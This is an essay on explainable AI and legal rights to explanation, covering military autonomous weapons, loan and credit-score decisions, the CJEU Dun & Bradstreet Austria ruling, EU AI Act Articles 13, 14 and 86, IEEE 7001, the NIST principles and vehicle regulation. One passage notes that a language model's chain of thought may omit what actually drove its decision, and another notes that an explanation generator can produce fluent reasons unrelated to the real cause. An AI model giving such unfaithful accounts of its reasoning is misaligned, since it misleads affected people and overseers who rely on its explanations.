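Armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets for decades, and some of these weapons have to work when nobody can supervise them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations of such systems help designers and troubleshooters much more than soldiers in the field. Many existing weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a simple rule, and a soldier needs to know when it works and when it doesn't. Nobody is there to read an explanation at the time if a weapon acts unsupervised. If somebody is supervising it, a short explanation may leave out what matters, and a full one takes too long to read in combat.

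Wood compares an opaque military system to a combat dog. A dog's handler can't look into its mind but has trained with it and can usually predict what it will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his family's dog, including one for food the dog suspects is there and another for food it knows is there. A stranger couldn't tell them apart, even after reading a description of all six. Soldiers should likewise train with one particular system until they know its habits. Wood fears that explanations could undermine this training by leading commanders to think that anyone can operate the system.

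The argument fits the car's supervisor, who mostly needs to predict what the car will do, better than it fits the investigator. Wood's main example of failure supports the argument less clearly. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork, too much confidence in the ship's combat system and a badly designed interface, and argues that making the system explainable would not have addressed the real problem. But an interface that clearly shows what a system has detected is a simple kind of explanation, so the example also supports giving operators better information.

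Familiarity also has limits. A dog handler learns from behaviour they see often, but no supervisor will see a failure that happens once in 100 million miles often enough to get used to it. Unlike a dog, which changes slowly, every car in a fleet can change overnight with a software update. Supervisors would then need to know which of their old expectations still hold, which they can't learn from experience with the previous version.

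## When is an explanation owed, whatever it does for trust?

Tests and limits can make a system safe enough to use without anyone explaining its decisions, but they do little for a person it has already refused or injured. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications, and 980 of the rejections are correct. The 20 applicants wrongly rejected gain nothing from that record. They need to know what went wrong in their case, whether or not they trust the software.

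### Reasons to contest, correct and claim

One argument for a right to an explanation starts from the right to challenge a decision. If people have that right but can't use it properly without knowing the reasons for the decision, whoever made the decision owes them those reasons. This argument doesn't depend on whether explanations improve trust, so the disappointing results of experiments on trust and reliance don't count against it.

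How much an organisation has to explain depends on what the person can do next. A rejected applicant may want to correct an error in the bank's data, object to an unfair criterion, or find out what to change before applying again. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car needs evidence for a claim. People may also need an explanation to give informed consent to a decision process that uses AI.

An explanation can also help people decide not to complain. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, cites an earlier EU court ruling on information held by the police. The judges held that people should be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether it is worth going to court.

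An applicant still needs the software's reasons even if a bank employee will look at the case afresh. Without them, the applicant has to guess which evidence to bring, and an employee who has seen the software's result may be reluctant to depart from it. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that rights to an explanation expect too much of individuals, most of whom lack the time and expertise to use them. That is a good reason not to make explanation the only protection, but it doesn't justify withholding reasons from someone who asks.

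### Scrutiny and trust

Explanation and trust may work against each other. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that they require opposite attitudes. A doctor who uses software to help with prescriptions has to keep asking whether its reasons fit the patient in order to benefit from its explanations. But the paper adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust, on which trusting something means no longer asking whether it is reliable. So if an explanation leads the doctor to trust the software, the doctor may stop reading later explanations carefully. This argument fits the student dropout experiment, in which most participants missed the hidden instruction.

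The conflict is weaker if trust means something less absolute. Under Lee and See's definition, a person can trust a car and still monitor it. People can also scrutinise only some cases, like the supervisor who checks only the proposals with a warning flag. But that protects only the cases somebody selects, and 20 of the 100 wrong proposals had no flag.

The paper suggests giving the two tasks to different people. A loan officer could rely on well-tested software while someone else examines its reasons. The rejected applicant is well placed to do this because they have a strong motive to look for mistakes. Engineers can also do it after a malfunction, when they need to decide what to repair rather than whether to trust the system.

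### Explanations as controls

Explanations can help people inside and outside an organisation detect errors after a decision is made. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them may know that the payment was somebody else's. The bank's compliance staff don't know whose payment it was, but they can check thousands of explanations for patterns that no applicant could see, such as the use of a criterion that the bank's own policy forbids, and can show the results to a regulator.

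Explanations can be useful as a control even if few people ask for them. Suppose the 20 wrong rejections all come from one fault in the bank's records. One rejected applicant in ten requests an explanation, and eight in ten of those explanations reveal the error to the person. Each of the 20 then has only an 8% chance of discovering it, so on average fewer than two do. But the chance that at least one of them does is

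1 − (1 − 0.08)²⁰ ≈ 81%.

If the bank investigates that one complaint properly, it can correct all 20 decisions. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, because people who never ask can benefit from those who do. The example also supports BEUC's proposal that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If the bank sent an explanation with every rejection and half the applicants read it, about eight of the 20 would find the error themselves.

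All of this depends on the explanation being faithful. If it leaves out the missed payment, neither the applicant nor the compliance staff will find the fault.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a bad credit risk. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what the credit agency owed her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

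Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when an organisation obtains their data and later on request. Although a company other than Dun & Bradstreet refused the contract, the Court treats calculating a credit score as an automated decision in itself, as NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* points out.

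The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which can't have been why the phone company turned her down. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she should receive:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the formula;
- the value she got for each factor;
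- the ranges within which different data received the same value; and
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", though not necessarily to that list. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges added that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

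That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which current methods can supply. Take an invented score of

20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 3 × years at the same address − 10 × missed payments,

where an applicant needs 40 points. Someone with an income of €32,000, two years at their address and one missed payment gets 32. They would have passed with an income of €48,000, or with no missed payment. If the payment was not theirs, the second statement shows them what to correct. The first would have been just as true but would not have revealed the error. A company that gives only one counterfactual can therefore steer the person away from a weak point. The judgment limits this, because people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used.

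The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Without the expert's list, CK can't check whether a short explanation meets it. The Court left part of that checking to data protection authorities and other courts. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to one of them, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally put trade secrets first.

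Opaque models make this duty hard to meet. A lender that uses a neural network can list the data it used and find counterfactuals by running the network again, if it has kept the version that made the decision. But it can't faithfully state the network's principles, because nobody knows them. A language model that reads applications would be even harder to explain. Its chain of thought may omit what influenced the decision, as the hint tests showed, so giving that text to the customer wouldn't reliably meet the duty. The model may also give different answers to the same application, in which case the lender would have to run each counterfactual many times and report, say, that nine of ten runs ended in approval.

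The law may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their position in October. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

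### The EU AI Act

The GDPR protects people from decisions made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act focuses more on the systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The company that develops a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is its *deployer*.

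*Article 13*, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. These must state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. People asked for similar information in interviews. The instructions must also describe any functions that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a system without such functions, as long as deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

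*Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and bring it to a safe stop. The duties to inform overseers call for more explanation, while the powers to override and stop the system limit harm. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which also limits harm without explaining anything.

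Requiring overseers to "remain aware" of over-reliance is probably the weakest of these measures. Even a specific warning did little to improve calibration in the skin-cancer study. An override is easier to check, because a tester can press the button and see what happens.

*Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would use the GDPR. Its main use is for decisions that a human makes with help from AI, which Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't cover.

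Such decisions are hard to explain faithfully even when the software is simple. To state the system's role, a bank would have to know how much its loan officer relied on the score. An officer may believe they decided independently even though they would have decided differently without it. The bank could have officers judge some applications without the score, but that would only show its average influence, not its effect on a particular decision. The bank also depends on the system's provider to explain the score itself, and Article 86 can require the bank to give that explanation even if the provider had no duty to make it possible.

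BEUC wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so they can complain to a regulator. It argues that the ruling in CK's case should guide how Article 86 is read, since both laws use the word "meaningful". That is plausible, but Article 86 refers to "the main elements of the decision", which is a narrow phrase for information about how a provider tested its software.

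The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

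The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the article itself, so it falls under the general date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows as unchanged. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them were postponed. The exemption for systems already on the market also seems to cover the whole Act, not just the postponed duties. On this reading, hardly anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, and a private bank that keeps an older system unchanged may never owe an explanation under it.

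### Voluntary standards

Two voluntary standards describe explanations in more detail than the laws do. IEEE 7001, published by an international engineering association, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert advisers. A car can therefore score well for investigators and badly for passengers. For users, the levels are roughly:

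1. a manual that explains how the system works, with example situations;
2. interactive training material;
3. a function that answers "Why did you just do that?";
4. a function that answers "What would you do if...?"; and
5. continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

The standard expects explanations to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action, but an explanation function may not meet that expectation. For example, an engineer could add a text generator to the braking car that answers the question at level 3 fluently, regardless of what raised the obstacle score. A level 4 answer, like a counterfactual, is easier to check in a simulator.

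The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), in a form its audience can understand (*meaningful*), and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (*explanation accuracy*). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output (*knowledge limits*). NIST treats the accuracy of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the decision.

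The principle of knowledge limits is a way to limit harm. In NIST's example, software that recognises birds is given a picture of an apple and should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming a species. Confidence and familiarity scores let it do this, but imperfectly. Declining to answer is also easier for a bird classifier than for a car, which has to respond to the steel plate in front of it and risks being hit by the van behind if it stops.

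### Rules for vehicles

The AI Act gives the braking car's passenger no right to ask why it stopped. Motor vehicles are on a separate list in Annex I, and under the amended Article 2, only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products on that list. Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. EU lawmakers still have to take requirements like those in Articles 13 and 14 into account when they write future vehicle rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to the same list, so the rules for a warehouse robot will come from machinery law. The law firm Steptoe notes that Article 86 also excludes safety components used to manage road traffic. Medical devices remain under Articles 13 and 14, but Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose insulin pump sets the wrong dose has no claim under it merely because the pump is a high-risk product.

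Vehicle rules rely mainly on tests, limits and records. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stands ready to take over. It requires a recorder that logs the date and time of events such as takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so a stop at 8 m/s² would be logged. Where the recorder has to store a reason, the reason comes from a short list that includes, for example, the driver taking over the steering. An investigator would learn that the car braked hard at 14:32, but not why the obstacle score was 90.

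The UN's broader rules for automated driving, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, follow the same approach. They require manufacturers to manage safety systematically, present a safety case (a kind of assurance case), pass tests and report problems once the vehicles are in use.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised car, and withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Explanations therefore go mostly to officials, and the Act gives passengers and victims no general right to one. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

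| Rule | Who receives what | When | If nobody can explain the decision | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Affected person: how their data led to the result, and human review | When data are obtained, on request, and after a decision | Complexity is no excuse | Explaining more; human review limits harm |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer: accuracy, known limits, any explanation functions | Before use | The provider need not supply explanation functions in every case | Explaining more, about the system as a whole |
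| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer: the means to understand, override and stop the system | During use | The overseer can disregard or stop it | Both |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | After a decision, on request | No answer in the article | Explaining more |
| IEEE 7001 | Five audiences: manuals, answers or records | Before, during and after use | The system gets a lower level | Explaining more |
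| NIST principles | Intended audience: accurate, understandable reasons | With the output | The system should not answer outside its limits | Explaining more; knowledge limits limit harm |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Investigators: a log of events | After an event | The recorder still logs the event | Limiting harm, with a record |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Authorities: safety information | Before approval, in use and after incidents | The company stays responsible | Limiting harm |

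### When nobody can give the explanation

If complexity is no excuse, as the ruling in CK's case implies, a company that can't adequately explain a fully automated decision about someone should use a simpler model or have a person decide. Having a person decide helps the customer only if that person makes the decision and can give reasons for it, instead of approving whatever the software suggests.

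Lawmakers can reduce an injured person's need for an explanation by changing what that person has to prove. Buiten and colleagues pointed out that a claim against a manufacturer needs evidence of a defect, which an opaque system can hide. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, so it has a reason to build cars whose actions it can explain.

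British law goes further for car accidents. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A pedestrian still has to show that the car caused the accident, but not why the neural network failed to recognise them. An event log or street camera footage may be enough. The insurer may want to find out why the network failed, and it has more money and better experts to do so.
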